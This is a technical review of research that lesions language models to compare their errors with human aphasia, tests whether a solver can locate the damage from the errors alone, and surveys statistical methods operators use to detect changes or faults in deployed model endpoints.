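Larger models were harder to impair. In Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, removing a matrix from a single layer caused no detectable symptoms. When Roll and colleagues lesioned several layers together, the effect again depended on the component. Zeroing 25% of the gate matrices made the model loop in 41% of its responses, compared with 2% for the key matrices. This follow-up was small and did not repeat the full experiment.

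Instruction tuning changed how many symptoms the models had more than which kinds. Instruction-tuned models had 81% fewer symptoms than their base versions, but the symptom profiles of the two versions were strongly correlated (0.857). Profiles from different model families were also very similar (cosine similarity of about 0.94), but loops and off-topic text dominate every family's profile and would make almost any two profiles similar.

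### How symptoms combine in people and in models

Roll and colleagues scored lesioned language models' responses and 6,000 samples from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech by people with and without aphasia, for the same symptoms. Meaning was unclear in 45.2% of the AphasiaBank samples and 14.4% of the models' responses. Repetition occurred in 10.9% of the samples and 43.4% of the responses.

The symptoms also combined differently in human texts and in texts by language models. Speech-language pathologists had labelled 306 human texts and 255 model texts for 19 symptoms. Of the 171 possible pairs of symptoms, 33 in the human texts had a phi coefficient above 0.2 (a modest association), compared with only three in the model texts. Fifty of the human texts fitted a template for a classical aphasia syndrome, and none of the model texts did.

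Part of this gap may arise because some symptoms are rare. A symptom that appears in 1% of responses would occur in only two or three of 255 texts, too few to learn much about which other symptoms accompany it. Roll and colleagues also do not say whether the 255 texts came from lesioned models. The comparison supports the claim that model errors rarely form human syndromes more strongly than the claim that they form no groups of their own.

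### Lesions chosen to imitate aphasia

Three other studies report closer resemblances to patients. Two focus on Broca's aphasia, in which speech is effortful and ungrammatical but comprehension is relatively good, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared two related models in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*. OLMo is a dense model, which uses all its feed-forward units for every token. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has 64 feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router selects eight of them for each token.

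The researchers fine-tuned copies of both models on speech by people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and recorded which units contributed most to the training. Then, in the original models, they overwrote up to 2% of the units with random weights, starting with those that had contributed most. For OLMoE, 2% is about 20 of its 1,024 experts.

On a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test, lesions chosen in this way lowered the models' scores more than random lesions of the same size did. In the dense model, the Broca and Wernicke lesions soon became about equally harmful. In OLMoE, the mixture-of-experts model, the Wernicke lesions did more harm, and the gap was widest at about 2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that functions are easier to separate in a mixture-of-experts model than in a dense one.

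These scores measure severity, which can be the same in two very different disorders. There is much less evidence about the type of disorder. A separate classifier assigned 80–95% of outputs to the intended aphasia, but those outputs came from the models fine-tuned on patients' speech, not from the lesioned ones. For the lesioned models, the paper gives sample answers to one question, "How are you today?" After a Broca lesion, OLMoE answered only "Yes". After a Wernicke lesion, the dense model replied, "You are not an AI model."

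The random control also doesn't rule out the possibility that units important for training on patients' speech are important for training on any text. To show that these units are specifically linked to aphasia, one would need to compare them with units that matter equally for ordinary speech.

*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* tries to match the errors that 278 individual stroke survivors made on a naming test with 175 pictures. The researchers used LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images, and added random noise to the weights in one of its 40 language layers. They tested 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units affected and noise strength, each with 50 random seeds.

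Each answer fell into one of seven categories: correct, no response, invented words, and four kinds of wrong word, those resembling the right one in meaning, in sound, in both or in neither. The number of answers in a category matched a patient's if the difference was within the variation expected when a patient takes the test twice. For 97.8% of patients, at least one run matched in six or more categories, and for 79.5%, at least one run matched in all seven.

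Selecting the best of 50 seeds greatly raises the match rate. If a setting had a 10% chance of matching a patient with any one seed, at least one of 50 independent seeds would match 99.5% of the time. When the researchers instead took the median result across the seeds at each patient's chosen setting, the share of patients matched in six or more categories fell from 97.8% to 55.8%.

They also found that random draws of five real settings matched 34.9% of patients, while random draws of five synthetic profiles matched 25.8%. They attribute the gap to the way errors combine in the lesioned model. But the synthetic profiles have no correlations between categories according to the main text, and keep those correlations according to the supplement, so it is unclear what the gap measures.

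Lesioning the model rarely made it substitute words that sound like the right one. These errors peaked at about 8% of responses, in the most susceptible layer, compared with an average of about 38% in patients who mostly make this type of error. The researchers suggest that the model cannot look up words by their sound, so damage produces invented words instead.

### A search for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia

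*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched directly for sets of attention heads whose removal would make a model sound like a patient with aphasia. The researchers first trained a classifier on people's retellings of Cinderella and instructions for making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The classifier distinguishes healthy speech, three groups of aphasia and "model scrambles", which are garbled outputs that no patient would produce.

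The search has three steps:

1. Remove each head alone and rank the heads by how strongly the classifier then favours the target, such as Broca's aphasia.
2. Remove heads together in that order until the classifier gives the target a probability above 0.5.
3. Restore any head that the lesion doesn't need to stay above 0.5.

The researchers tried this search on seven models with two stories and three targets (Broca's, Wernicke's or any aphasia), and it reached the target in 38 of the 42 settings. Among the methods that learned lesions from patients' transcripts and used the classifier only to select and prune them, the best reached the target in 10. Human experts agreed with the classifier's labels for 90% of the lesioned models' answers, so the search probably did not just exploit quirks of the classifier.

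The two syndromes involved many of the same heads. For the same model and story, the Broca and Wernicke lesions shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, and across all pairs they shared three times as many heads as expected by chance. When removing a single head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93.

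The syndromes were also confined to the answers that the search had used. When the researchers gave the lesioned models new prompts, the Broca and Wernicke lesions produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers. The lesions still impaired the models on new prompts. The median number of aphasia symptoms in answers to open-ended prompts rose from zero to 2.7, and scores on 15 short questions fell from 8.5 to 4.

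The models could maintain a syndrome across prompts. The researchers also steered intact models by adding a vector to the residual stream, calculated from the difference between patients' and healthy speakers' transcripts. On new prompts, the classifier found the intended syndrome in 67 of 153 steered answers, compared with 1 of 139 answers from lesioned versions of the same models. An operator who sees one Broca-like answer from a faulty model therefore has little reason to expect another, and even less reason to suspect a particular set of attention heads.

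### Why a successful search does not identify a lesion

A search shows that at least one lesion has a given effect. Diagnosis also requires knowing how many other lesions have the same effect and where they are.

Suppose there are a million possible lesions and a share r = 0.001 of them make a model sound like a patient with Broca's aphasia. If a search tries N lesions at random, the probability that it finds at least one of these is

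1 − (1 − r)^N

With N = 5,000, the search has a 99.3% chance of finding a lesion that has the effect. But 1,000 different lesions have it, so an observer who sees only the errors still has 1,000 candidates. That might be enough for a diagnosis if all of them were in one layer, but a search that stops at its first success can't show whether they are.

In the picture-naming experiment, a randomly chosen setting matched a patient in at least six categories 13.4% of the time, which is an average of about 540 of the 4,000 settings per patient. Some patients are much easier to match than others, so the number for any one patient could be far lower or higher. When the same group later tried to infer lesions from errors, estimates with the wrong layer often fitted as well as those with the right one.

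A lesion result can be more informative if experimenters choose which components to remove before they see any errors. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a test that neuroscientists use to locate language areas in the brain. They looked in 18 language models for units that responded more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words. Removing these units severely impaired performance on language tasks, while removing the same number of random units did not.

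This prediction could have failed, whereas a search keeps only the lesions that succeed. The random control also rules out the number of missing units as the explanation, but the selected units could still be more important for everything the model does. In similar tests for reasoning and social inference, AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units in some models but not in others, so a map of these abilities in one model may be useless for diagnosing another.

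### Facts or standards?

The studies use very different tests of resemblance to patients:

| Study | Lesions compared with patients | What counts as resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Roll and colleagues | all lesions, averaged | similar rates and combinations of 19 symptoms |
| Wang and colleagues | units selected using patients' speech | a lower clinical score, plus sample answers |
| *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* | the best of 200,000 runs for each patient | similar counts in at least six of seven categories |
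| *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* | heads found by a search | a classifier probability above 0.5 for one answer |

Most of the disagreement is about these standards. The errors from an average lesion can be quite unlike any patient's, even if the best of many thousands of lesions produces a close match. Even Roll and colleagues found some resemblances. The profile of models with lesioned key matrices had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with that of people with anomic aphasia, who have trouble finding words. But its similarity to the profile of healthy speakers was 0.70, so the match is not very specific.

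The type of lesion may also matter. Roll and colleagues set weights to zero, while the picture-naming researchers added noise. In an earlier comparison with 81 patients, the picture-naming researchers matched 36.5% of patients in all seven categories by adding noise, but only 6.7% by setting weights to zero.

Some results were consistent across experiments. Lesions in early layers did the most harm in both the small text models and LLaVA, whose average accuracy was 20% with noise in the first layer and 72% with noise in the last. In both experiments, the models made fewer errors based on the sounds of words than patients do. In dense models, lesions intended to cause different syndromes overlapped considerably, both in their effects on a clinical score and in the heads they involved.

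Some apparently conflicting results come from lesions that are hardly comparable. Removing one matrix from one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model had no detectable effect, yet adding noise to one layer of LLaVA, whose language model has 13 billion parameters, could make it fail almost completely. The noise affected every matrix in the layer, and at the settings used, the typical change to an affected weight was larger than the weight itself.

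Invented words were most common after early lesions in the small text models, but after late lesions in LLaVA. The models, tasks and lesions all differed, so any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Whatever the cause, an operator who saw invented words would place the damage early or late in the network depending on which catalogue of errors she consulted.

A language model's errors help locate damage when they differ according to where the lesion is, whether or not they resemble the errors of human patients. If damage to each layer caused its own distinctive error, the model would be easy to diagnose, even if no person had ever made those errors. But the errors would give no clue to the damage's location if lesions anywhere in the model could reproduce every known aphasia.

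## Can the errors alone reveal where the damage is?

Researchers can test whether errors reveal the location of damage by lesioning a network, showing a solver only the network's answers, and comparing the solver's guess with the actual damage. Yang and colleagues did this in August 2026 with LLaVA 1.6, the picture-naming model that the same group had earlier lesioned to imitate stroke survivors. Their solver estimated the extent of the damage moderately well but rarely identified the right layer.

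### Training the solver

Each lesion had three settings:

- the layer, one of 40;
- the extent, meaning the share of the layer's 5,120 units affected, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points;
- the noise level σ, from 1.0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1.

The researchers applied multiplicative noise to every weight attached to an affected unit. They tried every combination, which gave 40 × 11 × 11 = 4,840 lesions. Each lesioned copy then named 175 line drawings, and a classifier sorted its answers into the seven categories from the earlier study.

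The researchers calculated 166 features from each copy's answers. Only seven were the rates of the categories, and five more came from simple arithmetic on those rates. Others measured properties of the text, such as answer length and how often words recurred, or summarised the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. The largest group measured how close the answers were in meaning to the correct names.

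The solver, a small neural network, turned these features into a probability for each of the 40 layers, plus an estimate μ and a variance s² for both the extent and the noise. Training minimised

−log p(true layer) + ½ G(extent) + ½ G(noise), with G(y) = ½ [log s² + (y − μ)²/s²]

The first term gives no credit for naming a neighbouring layer, but the other two give credit for close estimates. The researchers trained the solver on 3,389 lesions and tested it on 726 others. They repeated the procedure ten times, generating new lesions each time.

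### What the solver recovered

The solver identified the exact layer in 14.8% of cases, compared with 2.5% for guessing. It came within five layers in 77.6% of cases, compared with 27.5% for always choosing a middle layer. Its estimates had an R² of 0.57 for extent and 0.32 for noise.

These R² values correspond to fairly large errors. Always guessing an extent of 50% would give a typical error of about 32 percentage points, compared with about 21 for predictions with an R² of 0.57. For noise, the typical error falls only from 0.32 to 0.26.

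Most of the information about location came from features other than the types of error. In a supplementary experiment, Yang and colleagues trained solvers on smaller sets of features:

| Features | Exact layer | Within five layers | Average distance from true layer | Extent (R²) | Noise (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the middle) | 2.5% | 27.5% | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 error rates | 4.9% | 35.1% | 12.6 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
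| 12: error rates and arithmetic on them | 4.9% | 37.5% | 12.1 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 50: also text, confidence and repeated words | 13.7% | 74.0% | 5.0 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 166: also similarity in meaning | 14.7% | 77.7% | 4.6 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

Given only the seven error rates, the solver's answers were further from the true layer, on average, than if it had always guessed the middle of the network. This is partly because training rewarded only exact answers, but the solver also did only slightly better than picking layers at random, which would have given an average distance of 13.3.

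If k layers were indistinguishable, the best possible solver would choose the right one 1/k of the time. By this measure, an exact-layer accuracy of 14.8% corresponds to about seven indistinguishable layers, and 4.9% to about 20, half of the model.

Yang and colleagues report that the solver could recover the intensity of the damage but only the approximate location. This difference depends on which features the solver has. With all 166, its estimates of the layer correlated at 0.77 with the true values, about the same as its estimates of extent (0.78) and better than its estimates of noise (0.58). Location looks much worse in the headline figures because the researchers scored it by exact hits. With the seven error rates alone, the correlation for the layer falls to 0.31 while the one for extent is still 0.74, so the difference does hold when the solver has only the error profile.

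Some layers were much easier to identify than others. The solver found the right layer for 36.1% of lesions in the first three layers, 10.0% in layers 3–18 (counting from 0), 14.4% in layers 19–35 and 19.5% in the last four. The best result was 45%, for layer 0.

An operator needs the reverse figure, which is how often the solver is right when it names layer 0. Suppose it also names layer 0 for 3% of the lesions in each other layer. If all 40 layers are equally likely to fail, the probability that layer 0 is really at fault is

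0.45 / (0.45 + 39 × 0.03) = 0.28

### Applying the recovered lesion to a fresh copy

The researchers then tested whether the solver's answers could reproduce the errors. They generated another full set of 4,840 lesions, estimated each one's settings from its features, and applied the estimated lesion to an undamaged copy of LLaVA. They had the copy name the same pictures and compared its seven error rates with those from the original lesion. They counted a reproduction as highly faithful if the two sets of rates had a cosine similarity above 0.85 and a correlation above 0.90.

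By this standard, 81.4% of the reproductions succeeded. The success rate did not differ significantly between cases where the solver had named the right layer and cases where it had named a wrong one.

The standard is fairly loose. Suppose the original model names 90% of the pictures correctly and gives no response to the rest. The copy names 70% correctly, makes semantic errors on 20% and gives no response to 10%. Both measures are about 0.96, so the reproduction passes, even though the copy makes 35 semantic errors and the original makes none.

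The test also compares only the seven error rates, which contain little information about the layer. It leaves out the features that roughly tripled the solver's accuracy, including the length of the answers and the model's confidence. A lesion in the wrong layer might therefore pass even if its answers were visibly different from the original ones.

Yang and colleagues also replaced parts of the solver's estimate, using another set of lesions:

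| Layer | Extent and noise | Highly faithful reproductions |
|---|---|---|
| estimated | estimated | 79.9% |
| random | estimated | 62.8% |
| estimated | average of all lesions | 42.4% |

The layer matters, since choosing it at random lowered performance by 17 percentage points. This is compatible with the earlier finding that right and wrong layers did equally well, because the wrong layers the solver chose were mostly close to the right ones. Neighbouring layers may be nearly interchangeable in this test even if distant ones are not.

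Intensity mattered more than layer, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The average lesion affects half of a layer's units, so substituting it for a very mild one severely damages a nearly intact model. This substitution lowered the average cosine similarity by 0.49 for lesions with an extent of 20% or less, compared with 0.17 for extents of 30–50%. Intensity still mattered more among lesions of 30% or more, where the average drop was 0.25. Random layers could have lowered similarity by at most 0.20 there, even if they had not lowered it at all for milder lesions.

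The supplement also reports no control in which the layer, the extent and the noise were all random, so we can't tell how many reproductions would succeed by luck. Some certainly would, because many severe lesions lead to the same outcome, a model that hardly answers at all.

### Why a faithful reproduction does not prove the location

For an observed error profile E, let C(E) be the set of lesions that would produce a profile close to E. If the solver's proposed lesion closely reproduces E, then it belongs to C(E). This result identifies the damaged layer only if every lesion in C(E) is in that layer.

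A mild lesion in a fragile layer can produce the same error rate as a severe lesion in a robust layer. Suppose the error rate equals a layer's fragility multiplied by the intensity of the lesion. A fragility of 0.8 and an intensity of 0.25 give an error rate of 20%, and so do a fragility of 0.4 and an intensity of 0.5. If the solver infers the second lesion when the first one occurred, applying the second lesion to a fresh copy of the network will still reproduce the error rate exactly.

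Yang and colleagues fairly describe a successful reproduction as evidence that the recovered settings are sufficient to cause the errors. But something else may have actually caused them.

Making a symptom disappear can be equally weak evidence of where the damage is. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* tried to reverse 54 lesions that made models sound aphasic by removing the matching "aphasia" direction from the residual stream. The targeted symptom disappeared in 53 cases, but in 52 of them the model produced garbled text. Removing a random direction ended the symptom in 50 or 51 cases. A repair is good evidence about location only if it restores the normal answers and similar repairs elsewhere don't.

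### Redundant layers or uninformative features?

Yang and colleagues suggest that the damaged layer was hard to identify because many layers perform equivalent computations, so damage to any of them has the same effect. They acknowledge that the features may instead contain too little information.

They tried using only pictures that the intact model names correctly, and they tried giving the solver partial credit for nearby layers during training. Either change might have helped if the method were at fault, but neither improved the solver's accuracy. The 116 features based on meaning also added only about one percentage point, which suggests that more features of the same kind would not help much.

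Other results favour the second explanation. Adding 38 features about text, confidence and repetition raised the exact-layer accuracy from 4.9% to 13.7%, so the model's output contained information about location that the error rates had left out. Combining ten solvers raised accuracy from 16.3% to 18.7% on new lesions, so part of the failure came from the individual solvers. The solvers also had only about 85 training examples per layer, and none of their features recorded which pictures the model had misnamed.

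The earlier study of the same model is also evidence against a strong form of redundancy. With noise on half of a layer's units, *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* found mostly missing responses after lesions to the first ten layers, semantic errors mainly after lesions to layers 17–29, and invented words mainly after lesions to the last dozen layers at high noise. If the layers did the same work, lesions at equal settings should not produce such different errors. The solver's task is harder because it doesn't know the settings, and lesions of different intensities in two layers may produce similar errors.

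Even if lesions in two layers caused identical errors at every intensity, the layers need not be redundant. If either of two bridges on the same road collapses, no traffic gets through, but neither bridge is a spare for the other. If the layers were redundant in the usual sense, a lesion in one would cause no errors, because the intact layer would take over. Most of Yang and colleagues' lesions caused many errors. They found that lesions in different layers often have similar error profiles, which makes it hard to locate the damage from the errors alone but is little evidence of whether the layers can replace one another.

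### How the design affects the result

Of the 4,840 lesions, 440 had an extent of 0%, which left the model undamaged. The layer labels for these models were meaningless, so no solver could do better than chance on them. Including them makes the overall figures slightly understate how well the solver located real lesions. If it scored at chance on these 440, it named the right layer for about 16% of the damaged models and came within five layers for about 83%.

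The same cases make reproduction look easier and the layer look less important, because the choice of layer doesn't affect the model's behavior when there is no damage. If all 440 passed with both the estimated layer and a random one, the success rates for the real lesions would be 78% and 59%, instead of 80% and 63%.

Other features of the design made the task easier than a real diagnosis. The design limited faults to at most one layer, so the solver did not have to handle damage to two layers, the embedding matrix or the image encoder. It always outputs one of the 40 layers, whatever the input. A low probability for every layer might warn an operator that something is wrong, but a solver can also assign a high probability to the wrong layer when a fault is unlike any in its training.

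The researchers gave the solver such unfamiliar input when they applied it to the error profiles of 278 stroke survivors, filling in the 154 features that patients lack with averages from the lesioned models. Twelve of the patients were classed as not aphasic based on their test scores, which averaged 97 out of 100. The solver estimated that 39% of the units were damaged in these patients, on average around layer 18. For patients with Broca's aphasia, it estimated 55%, around layer 12.

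Yang and colleagues found that the estimated extent and layer of damage differed significantly between aphasia syndromes, which they take as a sign that the solver generalises beyond its training data. Severity probably explains part of the difference, since the syndromes differ greatly in how many pictures patients can name. When the researchers grouped patients by severity alone, the differences in extent were only slightly smaller than those between syndromes, but the differences in layer were less than half as large. Nobody can check the layer estimates for patients, because people do not have transformer layers.

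The lesions were also much larger than most faults in a deployed model. Even at the lowest noise level, σ = 1, about 16% of the affected weights change sign, and at σ = 2 about 31% do, whereas rounding a weight to fewer digits never reverses its sign. The smallest nonzero lesion affected 512 units, and so more than ten million weights in the attention matrices alone, whereas a single bit flip changes one weight. We can't tell from these experiments whether milder damage would leave more specific errors, because the rest of the model would still work, or too few errors to diagnose.

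Finally, the solver was tested only on the kind of lesion it had trained on. A strength of the study is that it used fresh sets of lesions, which shows that the solver had not merely memorised particular random weights. Whether it could locate zeroed weights, flipped bits or the effects of fine-tuning remains untested. Guest and colleagues found in much smaller networks that two kinds of damage in the same place can cause different errors. A more realistic test would train the solver on noise and then measure whether it can locate one of these other faults.

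### Mapping a model's errors onto the human brain

Researchers from the same group had earlier tried to interpret a model's errors with the help of human brain scans. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, began with stroke survivors who had completed a picture-naming test (214 people) or a sentence-completion test (184 people). For each of 24 regions on the left side of the brain, they fitted a linear model that predicts the damage from the patient's errors:

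damage to region r = b_r0 + Σ_j b_rj e_j

Here e_j is the rate of error type j, and the numbers b are fitted to the patients' data. In patients left out of the fitting, the best of these models explained 26% of the variance in damage to its region, so even in humans the errors only partly reveal where the damage is.

The researchers then added noise to single layers of LLaVA and gave it the same tests. They entered each lesioned model's error rates into the formula, which produced a predicted brain lesion. They found the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's, averaged those patients' real lesions, and correlated this average with the prediction. For comparison, they repeated the averaging and correlation with 2,000 random sets of five patients.

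The patients with similar errors matched the prediction better than random patients did for 67.1% of 1,987 lesioned models in picture naming and 68.3% of 2,228 in sentence completion. The median correlation rose only slightly, by 0.073 for naming and 0.081 for sentence completion. The mean for naming rose by just 0.013, so for some models the patients with similar errors must have matched considerably worse than random patients did.

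These results support the claim that a lesioned language model can produce error profiles similar enough to human ones for the formula to apply. But the test doesn't use any information about which layer was lesioned. If a random-number generator had produced the same error rates, the predicted brain lesions and correlations would have been the same. The test mainly checks whether the formula links certain errors to the right brain regions in people.

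The check is also lenient, because the researchers fitted the final formula to all the patients, including those whose lesions later served as the comparison. They found that models with mostly semantic errors mapped onto the brain's ventral language pathway, and those with mostly sound-based errors onto the dorsal one. They concede that this division may come from the patients' data rather than from the organisation of the language model. Two of the researchers declare ownership interests in companies that hold patents on the method.

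Fridriksson and colleagues propose a more relevant test for future work that would start with patients' errors and check whether different disorders consistently correspond to lesions in different layers. Conflicting results for LLaVA would make this difficult. Fridriksson and colleagues report that its first five layers were relatively robust to noise, whereas *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* found early layers the most vulnerable. Both studies multiplied weights in the same model by random numbers, but one included much milder noise and a second task. An operator would need to resolve such differences before trusting either study as a catalogue of faults.

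### What would make the location identifiable

The location of damage is identifiable if lesions in different layers never produce the same observations, whatever the lesions' intensity. Each new kind of observation should remove some candidates from C(E). For example, suppose the damage is in a single layer. If naming errors narrow it to layers 10–20 and errors in repeating sentences narrow it to layers 18–30, it must be in one of layers 18–20.

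More varied tasks would therefore help, but only if they depend on different layers. Seven error rates that add up to 100% give at most six independent numbers, and fewer if most of the rates simply rise with the severity of the damage. A second naming test would mostly measure the same numbers more precisely.

Testing patients on only one task can miss entire impairments. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* cites a study of 382 stroke survivors in which naming alone missed about 37% of those with impaired repetition and comprehension. Language models should also be tested on varied tasks, because a symptom may appear with only one prompt, as the Broca-like and Wernicke-like errors did.

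Recording which questions each model fails could add information without new tasks. Suppose a faulty model and two lesioned copies of its reference model each misname 35 of the 175 pictures, with the same error profile. One copy has damage in layer 12 and the other in layer 30. If failures were unrelated, any two models would fail on about seven of the same pictures. If the faulty model shares 25 failures with the layer 12 copy and eight with the layer 30 copy, layer 12 is the better candidate for the location of the fault.

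The real baseline would be higher than seven because some pictures are hard for any damaged model. The method also works only if models lesioned in the same layer, with different random weights, fail on more of the same pictures than models lesioned in different layers. Yang and colleagues could test this with little computation, since they already have the answers of thousands of lesioned models and training a solver took them only about 100 seconds. If exact-layer accuracy rose sharply, the redundancy explanation would lose much of its support.

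An operator can also use evidence from outside the errors. The solver learned from lesions spread evenly across the layers, so its output already contains a probability for each layer on the assumption that all are equally likely to fail. If π(ℓ) is the real chance that a fault strikes layer ℓ, the corrected probability is

P(ℓ | E) = p(ℓ | E) π(ℓ) / Σ_k p(k | E) π(k)

where p(ℓ | E) is the solver's estimate. Hardware records could supply π(ℓ).

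The correction assumes that the solver's probabilities are accurate, meaning that layers it gives a probability of 0.2 are at fault about 20% of the time. Yang and colleagues report how often the solver's first choice was right, but not whether its probabilities were accurate. The correction also needs realistic priors for the extent and type of damage, since the solver trained on equal numbers of lesions affecting an entire layer and lesions affecting a tenth of one.

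## How is damage in a deployed model noticed and located?

Yang and colleagues' solver could only roughly locate the damaged layer from errors alone, but the operator of a deployed model usually has other evidence. She can compare today's answers with last month's, run the model on another machine and, if she controls the weights, record activations. It makes sense to establish first that the model has changed, then check whether the weights are responsible, and only then search for the damaged part.

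### Has the model changed?

An operator can look for damage by sending a deployed model the same prompts every day, but has to compare distributions of answers rather than single answers. Most deployed models choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so even an unchanged model gives different answers to the same prompt. Turning off this randomness doesn't entirely solve the problem, because the scores behind the tokens also fluctuate between identical requests, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly affect the calculation, as can the hardware it runs on.

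Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this purpose. It compares a sample of answers from a reference, such as the same model at an earlier date, with a sample from the model under suspicion. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt, y and y′, is the number of positions at which they have the same token:

k(y, y′) = Σ_i 1{y_i = y′_i}

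If P is the distribution of the reference's answers and Q that of the current model's, the distance between them is

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

where p and p′ are independent answers from P, and q and q′ are independent answers from Q. The first two terms measure how similar answers are within each sample, and the last measures how similar they are between samples. For example, suppose the reference answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" otherwise, while the current model answers "yes" 70% of the time. Two reference answers agree 82% of the time, two current answers 58%, and one of each 66%. The distance is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08.

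Two small samples from an unchanged model will also differ a little by chance. To allow for this, the operator can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recalculate the distance each time. If only 1% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Gao and colleagues tested for changes in five open models by asking them to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia. The changes were quantisation and watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in a model's text. With ten answers per prompt, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. It was much weaker at detecting the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. The test also detected a short period of fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, even though the passages came from Wikipedia. An operator can therefore detect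 a change without testing the skill that changed, but she can't tell from a positive result which skill it was.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints, each serving one version of Meta's Llama from one provider. Eleven gave different answers from the weights Meta had released. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, though the paper states that the company did not see the results before publication. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantisation, so a pass may sometimes mean only that a change was too small to detect. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applies the same test to unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, also warns that a pass does not guarantee that a service is faithful. The test covers only the prompts in the sample.

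A large distance does not necessarily mean a large loss of ability. On a programming benchmark, the distance between two endpoints explained only 39% of the variance in the difference between their accuracies. Some pairs were far apart even though both endpoints were less than 10% accurate. In one pair, the first model wrote incorrect code and the second wrote nonsense, a difference that would not show up in an accuracy score.

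### Watching a model continuously

An operator who tests an unchanged model every hour at the usual 5% threshold can expect about 438 false alarms a year. Lowering the threshold to 0.01% reduces this to about one, but makes real changes harder to detect. Continuous monitoring therefore needs a test that is more sensitive and takes little compute.

Chauvin and colleagues use log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. They send a prompt consisting of the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. After repeating this ten times for each of two versions of a model, they calculate

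S = (1/n) Σ_i |ā_i − b̄_i|

where ā_i and b̄_i are the average log-probabilities of token i in the two versions, and n is the number of tokens. Shuffling again shows whether S is larger than chance would explain.

An evaluation of the log-probability method used 290 slightly altered versions of five models, made by fine-tuning, pruning or adding noise. Given one altered and one unaltered model, the method scored the altered one higher 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the test by Gao and colleagues and 87.8% for repeated questions from an algebra benchmark. The log-probability method reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of the weights, chosen at random or by magnitude, while the test by Gao and colleagues did so only when half were removed. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly monitoring for a year would cost about $0.14 with log-probabilities and $146 with the test by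 Gao and colleagues.

The group then monitored 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months. It found about 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at one provider, Fireworks, and 0.8 at another, Chutes. But only 23% of the endpoints available through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log-probabilities.

A later method needs only the output tokens. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for "border inputs", which are prompts for which two tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the most likely next token. The method depends on temperature, T, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. If the scores of the top two tokens differ by g, and we ignore all other tokens, the probability of the first is

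1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

In an exact tie, g is 0 and each token has a probability of 50%. Suppose a small change to the weights raises g to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the first token's probability becomes 50.25%, and detecting the difference would take hundreds of thousands of samples. At a temperature of 0.001, it becomes 99.995%, and a few samples are enough. With an ordinary prompt, where g might be 1, the model would almost always output the first token at this lower temperature, before and after the change.

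To find border inputs, the researchers send random prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keep those that produce more than one output. For most of the commercial endpoints they tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. They report that the method detects changes about as well as methods that use log-probabilities and costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only output tokens.

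Short prompts work because fine-tuning and compression usually alter weights throughout a model, but damage may be much more local. If a token's row in the embedding matrix is corrupted, only inputs containing that token are affected, so the prompt "x" would usually miss it. In a mixture-of-experts model, a flipped bit in an expert can't affect the answer to a prompt unless the router selects that expert. The altered models in the 2025 experiments had changes spread across many weights, so we don't know how well these tests detect damage to a single matrix. An operator worried about such damage should use varied prompts.

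### Are the weights at fault?

A real change in a model's answers can also come from the software and hardware that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that worsened its Claude models' answers in August and September 2025. Anthropic attributed all three to its infrastructure and none to damaged weights.

| | Misrouted requests | Corrupted output | Faulty token selection |
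|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August (the account gives both dates) |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| What users saw | worse answers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | worse answers, with inconsistent results for the same prompt |
| Cause | some short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips | a compiler bug that could discard the most probable token |
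| Remedy | new routing rules, from 4 September | reversal of the change on 2 September | reversal on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

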